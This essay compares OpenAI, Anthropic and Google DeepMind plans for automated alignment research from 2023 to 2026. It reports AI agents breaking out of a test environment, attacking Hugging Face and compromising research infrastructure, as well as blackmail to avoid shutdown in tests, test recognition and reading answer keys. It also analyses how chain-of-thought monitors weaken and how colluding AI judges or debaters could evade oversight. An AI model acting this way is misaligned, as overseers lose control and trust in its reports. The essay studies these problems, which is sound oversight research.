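The success rates are closer to a test of the claim. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents completed researchers' tasks, and found that success generally increased between January and July. But people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. That level of intervention is compatible with OpenAI's definition of an intern, who works under direction. The results are weaker evidence about tasks lasting several days, for which OpenAI's text gives no success rate.

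OpenAI counted only tasks for which it could find a true outcome, and left out those where the classifier was uncertain. Tasks like getting a training script to run are easy to include, while hard-to-check tasks are the most likely to be left out. The success rate could therefore rise without any improvement on hard-to-check tasks, a limitation that matters more for alignment than for most other research.

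OpenAI sorted agents' output using Epoch AI's classification of AI research tasks, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, agents were producing more in every category, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of their output.

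This suggests that people still choose the problems, as OpenAI says they do, but the amount of text is a poor measure of influence. A one-paragraph plan can lead to hundreds of pages of code, and a researcher may change direction because of one suggestion from an agent. The figures are even less informative about who judges the results. According to OpenAI, people decide which ideas and results to pursue, and whether to scale up, pause or release a system. But if agents ran and summarised the experiments, those people may be judging an AI-written account, and OpenAI did not report how often they checked the underlying work.

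### Who had the ideas

The November update provided better evidence. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. Some of this increase may reflect a change in which tasks researchers delegated, a caveat that Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) attributes to OpenAI.

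Success also varied widely by task. The table combines figures from OpenAI's summary with two from the Russian technology site iXBT (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026).

| Task | Completed by agents on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
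| Writing code for systems that run finished models | 25% |

Agents were much better at watching an experiment than at building one. The 29% matters for alignment because researchers who want to know how a model behaves need to build situations in which to observe it.

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September, researchers working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with all the core ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One said Codex had found key insights, and another said their own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models, Infobae reported.

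This is the most direct evidence OpenAI has published on its own automated alignment research, though it relies on people's own accounts of who came up with which ideas. In the safety work on its two leading models, AI helped carry out people's ideas. That corresponds to assistance, with some review of delegated tasks, and is far from the 2022 plan, in which AI would do almost all the intellectual work.

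Staff also thought they were still better than agents at judging research. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reported that agents struggled to plan experiments, and that seemingly finished work could contain mistakes that took a lot of correcting. An outside test, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, found a similar lack of judgement. But one OpenAI pretraining researcher had no confidence that people would stay better at choosing ideas for long. If they don't, OpenAI will need another reason to leave those choices to people.

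### "An Alien Mind"

Pachocki published his essay on the same day as the announcement about the research intern. He distinguishes two meanings of alignment. Goal alignment is whether an AI tries to achieve the goal it has been given, which includes working out what people want and which instructions take priority. Value alignment is the ability to hold general principles and act reasonably on them when objectives conflict or a situation is unfamiliar or hostile.

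In an invented example, a research agent has to improve a model's score on a safety test and discovers that it can read the answers. An agent with good goal alignment may realise that the researcher wants a safer model and not use them. Value alignment has to cover cases where the researcher's wishes are unclear or the instructions are misguided. Pachocki accepts that the boundary between the two kinds of alignment is blurry, since serving a goal well requires some understanding of the values behind it. He considers value alignment more important in the long run, because future systems must keep human values whether or not they believe anyone is watching.

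He describes two main ways to train for alignment, each with a known weakness. In the first, another AI usually grades a model's actions against written principles, and training rewards actions that comply. This works well on average but depends on how well training covers the situations that arise later. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that violated the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere.

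The second way relies on what a model has already learned from text. Developers give it examples that encourage good behaviour, or try to bring out the part of its training data that resembles a well-behaved character. Pachocki worries that later training on very hard objectives can undo this. The model may keep producing thoughts that sound aligned while distorting them to justify whatever achieves the goal.

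Both weaknesses are failures of generalization. A satisfactory theory of generalization would let developers predict how a model will behave in situations unlike its training. Pachocki thinks they are unlikely to have one soon, "at least without the help of more powerful AI". Developers produce a model by repeating a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times, and they do not design the mechanisms that result. They can study some of those mechanisms but cannot fully describe how the whole system works. Large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise developers and become harder to interpret as models improve.

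So the essay gives automated alignment research the large task of helping to produce the theory that people lack. This task is awkward to delegate because people would have to decide whether to believe a theory from a system whose own generalization they could not yet predict. They could test the theory on weaker models, but would then need to know whether the results carried over to stronger ones, which is the question the theory was supposed to answer.

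### The decline of chain-of-thought monitoring

Without a theory, developers have to observe how models behave. Pachocki says that being able to check alignment techniques this way is now arguably more important than the techniques themselves. OpenAI's main bet has been chain-of-thought monitoring. Reasoning models owe much of their ability to the text they write before answering. If training rewards only the final result, a model has no direct incentive to write reasoning that hides bad intentions.

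The same principle led Leike to keep interpretability tools out of training. Pachocki writes that OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from users mainly to protect it from such pressure, and secondarily to prevent competitors from copying it. A model can act badly without reasoning about it in writing, so monitoring mainly covers the additional abilities a model gains from written reasoning.

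OpenAI's evaluations now show that this method is becoming less reliable. Pachocki gives three causes. First, models increasingly mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Second, models are getting better at thinking about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, they have become much more capable without writing any reasoning.

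Developers might address the first of these causes by separating private reasoning more clearly from outgoing messages. That would do little about a model that can shape its reasoning for a reader, and nothing about thinking that never appears as text. Pachocki hopes to combine reading a model's reasoning with monitors that have direct access to its internal activity. He calls the problems "not necessarily insurmountable", but expects the level of confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress.

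A move to internal monitors would also change what people understand, because a researcher can read a page of reasoning and judge it for herself but needs another tool to interpret internal activity. OpenAI's newer monitoring already works partly this way, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass possible problems to AI investigators. Staff receive the serious alerts, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The rule favours caution, but it gives staff little time and makes them depend on what the AI investigators have flagged.

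### Staying in the loop

Pachocki writes that the core challenge of automating AI research is to do so "in a way that keeps people a part of the continued improvement process". He also lists "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop" among OpenAI's highest priorities.

He does not describe those ways. The essay contains no list of decisions that people would keep, no standard for how much of the AI's research they would have to understand, and no method for telling whether their involvement had become a formality. OpenAI's companion post describes what people did in September 2026 but includes no commitment to continue it. He treats keeping people involved as an open problem, which fairly describes the state of the field but leaves the most important part of the plan unspecified.

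Pachocki wants binding safety standards for continued development, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Until such standards exist, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. He thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* had earlier raised the possibility of slowing the whole field, but as a question that safety research might help to answer.

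The power to stop a training run lets people control the research without taking part in it or understanding much of what the AI has done. To use that power well, they would need evidence of when to stop, and the essay's main source of such evidence is the monitoring that Pachocki says is getting weaker.

Pachocki's strongest argument against stopping is that the world needs powerful AI to defend it from other AI, starting with cyberattacks. Kahn calls this reasoning circular, because it responds to the dangers of powerful AI by building more of it, and finds it somewhat at odds with the call for slowdowns. Pachocki tries to reconcile the argument with that call by making the pace of development depend on confidence in safety, and he warns against using defence as an excuse for recklessness. This could work if developers can tell whether a defensive system is aligned, but by Pachocki's own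 account they can't yet be sure how such a system will act in new situations.

Mowshowitz, in *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, notes that companies can steer progress and have so far mostly steered it towards recursive self-improvement (RSI) and automated alignment researchers. OpenAI's public position on RSI is ambiguous. Two months after Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's research was aimed at RSI, the company stated that its reporting "should not be read as an intention to pursue full RSI". The statements are compatible if "full" means improvement without people, but neither defines what work people would otherwise keep.

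### Pauses and safety cases

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service in which models run code during training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August while staff did smaller runs to gather "more evidence of alignment".

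Such a pause can have only a limited effect, according to OpenAI's own data. On 7 August, OpenAI tightened restrictions on Astra after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical cyberattack abilities. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2% as researchers found other uses for the chips. The increase made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the other models already used about three times as much computing power as Astra, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concluded that debates about pace should consider where the freed computing power goes. It could go to alignment research, as Leike had proposed in 2023, but OpenAI did not report how much of it did.

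In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more regular procedure, under which developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to anticipate.

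According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers following the guidelines should avoid rewarding models that exploit loopholes, and should use both AI agents and people to check the training data. They should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block further training. Automated graders should not see a model's reasoning, which extends OpenAI's earlier rule to protect chain-of-thought monitoring. Tamper-proof records of agents' actions would help people investigate incidents. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't apply to using a finished model as a researcher inside the company.

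By 18 November, OpenAI described safety cases as a process it had introduced. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before public release. It had paused some internal training and held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards. It also measures how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, during training and before release. If the decline that Pachocki described continues, these measurements should show it.

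People have a definite role in the reviews. An internal advisory group can examine decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. But some of the evidence reviewers use comes from AI. OpenAI's strongest models test whether the containment holds, and automated systems monitor the training runs. Reviewers can refuse to let a model advance, but how well they can judge when to do so depends partly on this evidence.

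## Anthropic's strategy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic set out its strategy in company documents and in essays by senior staff. The company documents include *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the Responsible Scaling Policy (its rules for training and releasing more capable models), and two 2026 publications on how much of its research AI now does. The most specific statements about automated alignment research come from essays by Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at the company, and Jan Leike, who joined after leaving OpenAI. Both give their own views rather than the company's, and Bowman warned that most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few of his main points. Chief executive Dario Amodei also publishes personal essays, but he sometimes uses them to announce company goals.

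### A portfolio for three scenarios

Anthropic published its core views in March 2023, four months before OpenAI announced its superalignment team. Anthropic did not know how hard alignment would be, so it planned for three possibilities. In optimistic scenarios, existing methods are largely sufficient. These include human feedback and Constitutional AI, in which an AI judges outputs against written principles. In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is plausible but a large research effort can prevent it. In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic concentrated on the intermediate scenarios because research could make the most difference there. If the evidence pointed to a pessimistic scenario, its job would be to prove that safety methods were failing and raise the alarm.

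It is hard to tell which scenario is the real one because a model with good aims and a model that only pretends to have them can both pass a behavioural test. Anthropic expected successful work on training to produce models that passed even very hard tests, which could be very good or very bad news. It thought interpretability could distinguish the two kinds of model, though with great difficulty, and that other methods had almost no chance of doing so. It therefore made a "big, risky bet" on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a neural network into algorithms that people can follow. Researchers might then inspect a model much as programmers review code.

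Anthropic also gave scalable oversight a large role. It believed the only way to deal with unreliable human feedback was to have AI systems partly supervise themselves or help people supervise them, so that a little good human judgement could guide a lot of AI judgement. Most of the methods it listed, such as debate and tests written by models, were ways to train or test a system and would not necessarily help people understand it.

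A third idea, process-oriented learning, would have kept people much closer to the work. Developers would reward a model for following steps it could justify to people, rather than for reaching a good result by whatever means worked, so human experts would still understand the individual steps. Anthropic thought this might be the most promising way to train safe systems up to human level and somewhat beyond. The idea did not last as a general rule. Two years later, Bowman listed rewards for outcomes among the ordinary parts of training, and Leike wrote that reinforcement learning had become much more important than he had foreseen in 2022.

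On the five questions used to compare plans, the 2023 document mostly describes a conventional research laboratory. People chose the problems, expected to change them as results came in, and did the research with AI as an assistant. Coding models already made researchers more productive, and AI feedback replaced some human ratings. Anthropic wrote that more honest models could help with alignment research, but did not propose putting them in charge of it.

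Anthropic planned to judge results mainly by experiment. One group of researchers would develop training methods, and another would look for flaws in them. Anthropic hoped that process-oriented learning and interpretability would help people understand a lot, but it set no minimum for what they must understand. It also gave no figures for staff or computing power, and said only that it would adjust its allocation quickly as it learned more. It promised to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if they met safety standards, and those commitments became the Responsible Scaling Policy.

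### Getting AI to do the homework

Automated research became central in Bowman's *The Checklist* (2024), which divides the future into three periods. In the first, Anthropic prepares. The second begins when AI could replace people in any job they can do remotely, including AI research. Bowman summed up the purpose of this period as making the AI systems "do our homework". In the third, AI is broadly superhuman, and he hoped that by then Anthropic would have no important safety decisions left to make on its own.

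The hardest technical problem of the second period is to find a way, before the period ends, to align systems far more capable than people, or at least to guarantee that they will accept correction. Bowman expected human-level automated researchers to do much of this work. The people at Anthropic would need to stay informed enough to confidently assess its progress for themselves, which is a lower standard than understanding each step. He thought they could meet this standard because AI in this period would mostly succeed in human-like ways that people could at least loosely follow.

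Bowman thought the automated researchers would not need perfect alignment, because people would keep the highest-stakes decisions and would probably catch misbehaviour before it became a catastrophe. He also wanted safeguards strong enough to prevent serious harm even if a model tried to cause it. One team would challenge the other teams' safety claims, and the board would decide on the most important releases. He thought the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic could not solve itself was the lack of respected outside organisations to judge those claims. Any organisation Anthropic set up would have a conflict of interest.

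The plan depends on the second period lasting long enough to finish the safety research. Bowman warned that this period could end abruptly if AI sped up AI research enough. Yet he called staying close to the frontier perhaps the top priority of the first period, subject to strict safety rules, because safety researchers need access to the strongest models. A company that follows this advice helps bring about the acceleration that could cut its safety research short.

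### Trial and error

Bowman's next essay, *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), is about making the first automated researchers trustworthy. He thought models that could automate much of AI research might be only a couple of years away, and that nobody was likely to understand alignment properly by then. He expected people's understanding of alignment to resemble today's machine-learning engineering more than aerospace engineering. So he proposed relying on trial and error, with enough safeguards to catch the errors. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter.

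Developers would train a model with existing methods and audit both its behaviour and its internal computations several times during training. If they found signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, for example by reading training logs or tracing the behaviour to particular data. They would then go back to an earlier version of the model, change the training and try again. Once a model passed, they would release it gradually and keep monitoring it. Bowman guessed that this process would produce a model with no remaining warning signs after a fairly small number of attempts, and that this model would very probably be aligned.

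The second guess is more questionable. Leike's rule at OpenAI had been to keep the checks out of training so that a model could not learn to evade them. Bowman's process follows that rule within each training run but weakens it across runs, because developers keep retraining until a model passes. He acknowledged that with only two or three safeguards, even a handful of attempts could let a misaligned model through, but wrote that with excellent versions of all the safeguards he listed, developers might be able to repeat the process thousands of times.

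An example with invented figures shows why the number of safeguards matters so much. Suppose that every attempt produces a misaligned model, and that each safeguard misses it 30% of the time, independently of the others. Two safeguards would both miss it 9% of the time, so the chance of at least one misaligned model passing in ten attempts is about 61%. With six safeguards, the chance is less than 1%. But the miss rates can't be multiplied this way if the safeguards share a weakness. Bowman therefore wanted researchers who knew every safeguard to build misaligned models designed to get past them all. He noted that failure to build one would be only indirect evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in many ways.

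His evidence that detection works was encouraging but limited. In one exercise, researchers planted a fault in a model, and several teams found it. He also knew of almost no cases of naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing before release clearly could not have caught. That record covers only the faults people have noticed, in models less capable than the automated researchers he had in mind.

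Bowman did not expect the approach to work on models much better than people at reasoning, because such models would be harder to align and might find ways past the safeguards that no human tester had thought of. He hoped that automated researchers would be working on better methods by then. Unlike AI control, which aims to get useful work safely even from a badly misaligned model, Bowman's approach aimed to find out how aligned the model was. He stressed that the opinions were his own, but wrote that this thinking had already shaped major parts of Anthropic's safety research and that he was setting up a team to carry out the tests.

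### A race to see inside models

Bowman relied on interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, as one of his safeguards, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubted that it would be ready in time. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei described a race between interpretability and the growth of models' intelligence. He considered it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how the most powerful systems work.

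Single neurons are hard to interpret because a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers can use a technique called a sparse autoencoder to find combinations of neurons with clearer meanings, which they call features. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, so Anthropic may have found only about 3% of Sonnet's features, or less.

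Researchers had also begun to trace circuits, which are groups of features that work together. When someone asks Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". Amodei expected a model to contain millions of circuits, but people had found only a few by hand. Anthropic already used AI to label features and was working on automating the search for circuits. People reading the results would understand the model better but would depend on another AI's account of it.

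Anthropic aimed to use interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei was more cautious about a full diagnostic scan, which he compared to an MRI. He would bet strongly on having one within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. He also thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. If both estimates are right, such AI could arrive several years before the best tool for checking it.

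He proposed closing this gap by putting more researchers on the problem and gaining time. Restrictions on chip exports to China could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and they could use some of that time for interpretability before building the most powerful systems. He did not suggest a general slowdown. He wrote that the technology's progress was inexorable and that people could only steer it.

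### A researcher that people trust

Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, described the goal of this work in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). He wrote that he and his colleagues only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and "that we trust more than ourselves" to do it well, and do not have to align superintelligence themselves. He reasoned that if people could ever work out how to align superintelligence, a model with the same abilities could too.

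This was close to his goal at OpenAI, but he now had more evidence that it was achievable. Early in 2025 he had been nervous enough about deceptive and cheating models to write an internal memo. Over the next several months, newer versions of Claude did much better on automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke bad behaviour in the tested model and another scores the result. Simple changes to the training data also reduced harmful actions by AI agents, such as blackmail to avoid shutdown, to essentially zero on Anthropic's tests.

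Leike called these audits very imperfect but the best measure available. One problem is that a model may behave well because it recognises a test. While training Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found and removed a set of training data that made the model much more likely to recognise tests. The final version recognised fewer tests and behaved better, and Leike concluded that test recognition had probably played only a small part in the overall improvement.

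By the end of 2025, Claude was writing almost all the alignment team's research code, running standard experiments mostly by itself and reading most of the transcripts. It had passed the team's job interview for brainstorming research ideas. In an informal poll, alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. Most of this is still assistance, but researchers learn what a model actually does from transcripts, so they now often get their evidence about Claude's alignment through Claude.

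Leike wrote that developers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because they could read and understand what their models produced. His team had spent much of 2025 trying to improve oversight of hard-to-check tasks, without much progress and without knowing exactly why. His colleague Evan Hubinger took a similar position in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he adapted from a document for Anthropic staff. Hubinger considers most current language models "pretty well aligned", but he still regards alignment as unsolved despite recent improvements. Both men's confidence in today's models falls short of a method for aligning superintelligence, and Leike plans to build an automated researcher to look for one.

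Leike gave several reasons to think his plan could still work even though alignment research is itself a hard-to-check task. Some parts of the field have a usable score, such as performance gap recovered for weak-to-strong generalization or the results of automated audits. If models lack good judgement about which ideas are worth trying, they can try many, filter the findings and repeat the most interesting experiments. Even if people have to keep choosing which ideas to try, this takes very little of their time, so automating the engineering would let them get much more done.

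The last argument differs from Leike's position in 2023, when he wanted his team to concentrate on automating the choice of what to study. It is the strongest of the three because it does not require anyone to solve the hard-to-check part. The argument from scores is weaker, as Leike (2026) indicated in an April post on X. He wrote that most alignment research is "not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate. For that reason, Anthropic had given its automated researchers a problem about weak supervision, hoping that progress there would let them work on vaguer problems later.

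Repeating experiments can correct for chance, but it does little about an error that every copy of a model makes. A reader commenting on Leike's essay similarly objected that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, and that this protection is lost if one model, or several closely related ones, does most of the field's work. The reader added that research requires judgement calls throughout. A model that writes an experiment decides what to plot and which patterns to mention, so people can't separate out the doubtful parts and check only those.

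Leike answers such worries by saying that alignment is his team's own field, so its members will be able to read and understand what a human-level automated researcher does. They could probably do this for any one piece of work, but the problem of volume, which he acknowledged to Filan in 2023, remains. The essay also leaves open when people would stop checking work they can understand and hand it over to a model they trust more than themselves.

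### What Claude does at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives figures on the company's progress in automating AI development as a whole, not alignment research specifically. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality. Research staff's median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as without AI, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

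People still had the advantage in deciding what to work on, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. To look for signs that this might change, Anthropic studied 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked them to choose the next step. Another copy of Claude, which was given the session's outcome, compared each model's choice with the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

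Anthropic deliberately chose moments at which the person could have done better, so the comparison does not show that Claude has better judgement than the company's researchers, and Anthropic did not claim that it does. The comparison is more useful for measuring improvement between models, although a Claude judge may favour the kind of suggestion that Claude makes. Choosing the next step in a project is also easier than choosing the project. In the company's best-known test of automated alignment research, published in April 2026, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule.

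Faster work has made human review the bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* calls this an example of Amdahl's law, which holds that when one part of a process speeds up, the slower parts limit the whole. Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer check every proposed change to its code. Anthropic tested the reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. That is a substantial gain, but most of the bugs would still have got through. Mistakes in alignment research are harder to catch, because a wrong conclusion about a future model may not cause a visible failure until someone builds that model.

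In September 2026 Anthropic added its index of research automation, based on Epoch AI's scale. It put 26% of the work at level 4, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic calls this level "leads", though a person still supervises. Mint reported that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or 4.

Anthropic used Claude to rate how much Claude had done, based on internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today, the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. An error that stayed the same from month to month would affect the trend in the ratings less than their level, but the error could vary if the models making the ratings changed.

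The index does not show how much alignment research Claude leads. Mint, Business Today and Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* each give one automation figure for AI research as a whole and none for alignment. The only separate figures are the 6% and 12% shares of computing power, and their scope is uncertain because Mint describes them as "safety work" and Ghaffary as "safety monitoring". The difference matters because computing power used to monitor agents does not produce alignment research.

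In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in the month. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards. Mint reported that this system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of the most serious cases to people.

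Business Today reports that one or two transcripts per thousand are flagged, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People therefore review roughly one case through this system for every one or two million transcripts. Researchers also see the results of the tasks they set, and the system is meant to find dangerous behaviour, not weak research. But because it selects the cases an AI rates worst, it can't show how often the AI misses something. A random sample read by people, as Leike proposed in 2023, would be better for that.

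### Gaining time

Anthropic's June publication described three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, which the company thought unlikely. In the second, AI does most of the development while people set directions and judge results. The Decoder reported that Anthropic sees itself on this path. In the third, AI improves itself without needing people to direct it. According to Scientific American, the company said it would be good to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development so that society and alignment research could keep up.

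Anthropic wanted several leading companies in different countries to be able to stop together and verify that the others had stopped. It did not offer to pause alone, arguing that a competitor would then take the lead and the world would gain no time to deliberate. This position matches a change in its Responsible Scaling Policy. When Bowman wrote his checklist in 2024, the policy required Anthropic to pause if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate. Version 3, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

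In 2025 Amodei had hoped to gain time for interpretability by keeping China behind. He went further in September 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for a coordinated slowdown to leave more time for safety measures, according to Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research*. His three steps were outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others. Ghaffary reported that the evaluators would get access to systems and data comparable to employees', which could provide a check on the ratings Claude now gives its own work. The other two steps depend on competitors and governments, and President Trump rejected the idea of new rules.

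A real slowdown would also change the case for relying on automated researchers. In 2025, Bowman wrote that developers would ideally understand alignment thoroughly before using such systems for important work. He settled for trial and error because that understanding could take many years to reach, and he did not think competition would let developers wait.

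## Google DeepMind's 2025 approach and its 2026 update

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the company's plan for the safety of artificial general intelligence in April 2025. They gave most weight to helping people judge what AI systems do, and expected AI to take over safety research gradually. Samuel Albanie, a co-author, told Filan in *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* that they wanted to lay out a research agenda and expose it to criticism. When Filan remarked that most of it would look familiar to people in the field, Albanie said he thought that might be a sign of the field's maturity.

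The plan covers AI that performs at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Albanie explained that the comparison is with people who already have the skill, so a test of English writing would compare the AI with literate, fluent adults. The plan leaves new risks from superintelligence for later. Shah and colleagues thought very powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they favoured methods that developers could quickly add to their existing training process.

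### Oversight as the starting point

The plan for misalignment starts with good oversight, in which people use the AI's help to judge reliably whether an output is good or bad. Developers train the model on those judgements. They then look for further situations in which the model needs oversight, since a model that behaves well in training can behave badly elsewhere. They also restrict and monitor the model to limit the harm it can do if these steps fail.

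Shah and colleagues' standard for oversight is that a person should judge an AI's output as well as if they understood all the AI's reasons for producing it and had unlimited time to reflect. This standard follows from their definition of misalignment as knowingly causing harm, since an overseer who knew everything the AI knew, and always judged it correctly, could rule misalignment out. For example, if an overseer asks about the side effects of a plan the AI has proposed, the AI must either reveal the harmful ones or decide to hide them. An overseer with full knowledge of the AI's reasoning would see a decision to hide them.

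"Everything the AI knew" includes habits it picked up in training and cannot describe, much like a person's unconscious biases. The phrase excludes harm that neither people nor the AI foresaw, such as a newly designed compound that turns out to be destructive. Shah and colleagues rely on other precautions for such harm.

The standard concerns the quality of the judgement, so the person does not need to have all this understanding. For example, someone might correctly reject a contract of several thousand pages after reading a few lines. The plan therefore requires less human understanding than Anthropic's 2023 idea of process-oriented learning, in which experts would still have understood each step. Shah and colleagues want people involved in training, testing and monitoring, but would let them delegate parts of their judgement as their trust in the AI grows. They leave open what form human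 involvement should take.

Careful judgements take too many resources to make for every output, so developers have a less resource-intensive AI imitate them. They use this AI judge to train the model and to monitor it afterwards. The judge can cover far more situations, including rare ones in which a model that is safe on average might do serious harm. It must also detect when its judgement is uncertain and refer the case to a better overseer.

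An AI judge may itself be misaligned and deliberately ignore bad behaviour. Developers can address this by using an earlier model that they have already aligned as the judge. They can also test a judge by slightly altering real outputs to include bad behaviour and checking whether it reports them. Shah and colleagues think this testing works well because a colluding judge would have to overlook bad behaviour almost every time. Reporting even half of the cases would probably be enough to train the behaviour away or expose the model being judged. Testing could still fail if the judge and that model coordinate on a signal that the altered outputs lack.

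### A debate before a human judge

Google DeepMind planned to concentrate its oversight research on debate. In the contract example, expert lawyers would need a very long time to check the whole text. In a debate, a second AI looks for a flaw and shows the judge the few lines that contain it. The first AI can defend those lines, and the judge decides who is right. Training rewards the winner, so each AI benefits from finding flaws in the other's work and avoiding them in its own.

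In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) describe a debate in which one AI writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function gives the wrong result for a certain input, and the writer traces the function step by step to show that the result is right. The reviewer then claims that a software library used in one step does not work as the writer assumes. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version from the one documented. The judge looks up the version and declares a winner, but has learned only one fact about the software and very little about the rest of the change.

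Debate saves so much work because the judge sees only a small part of the argument. Suppose, for illustration, a claim rests on ten smaller claims, each of those on ten more, and so on for six levels. The full argument ends in a million basic claims, but the debate follows a single path, so the judge checks only one of them. A debater has to be ready to defend every path, because its opponent may choose any of them. Irving and other colleagues proved in 2018 that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can only do quick checks could settle any question that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory. This class of questions, called PSPACE, probably includes many that would take far too long to work out directly.

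With real debaters, training favours honesty only if it is harder to lie successfully than to expose a lie. Shah and colleagues describe this as a major focus of current research. A debater can cheat by calling a statement true on one path of the debate and false on another, since the judge sees only one path. Cross-examination makes this harder by letting a debater erase its opponent's memory of the debate, ask it whether the statement is true, and hold it to the answer.

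The judge can also be a weak point. Human raters may prefer longer answers, or answers that agree with their own beliefs, and Shah and colleagues suggest modelling such biases so that developers can correct for them. A model may also base a correct answer on reasons it cannot put into words, such as a statistical pattern learned from a huge amount of data, and a judge who hears only arguments might then rule against that answer. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes how even honest debaters who follow the rules can disclose unwanted information in what they write.

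Even so, Shah and colleagues preferred debate to weak-to-strong generalization. They were more hopeful about improving people's judgements than about understanding generalization well enough to rely on what a model learns from poor judgements.

### Obfuscated arguments

The judge sees only one path, and a dishonest debater can exploit this by breaking an easy question into many hard ones. The argument then contains an error that nobody can locate, even if the opponent knows the conclusion is false.

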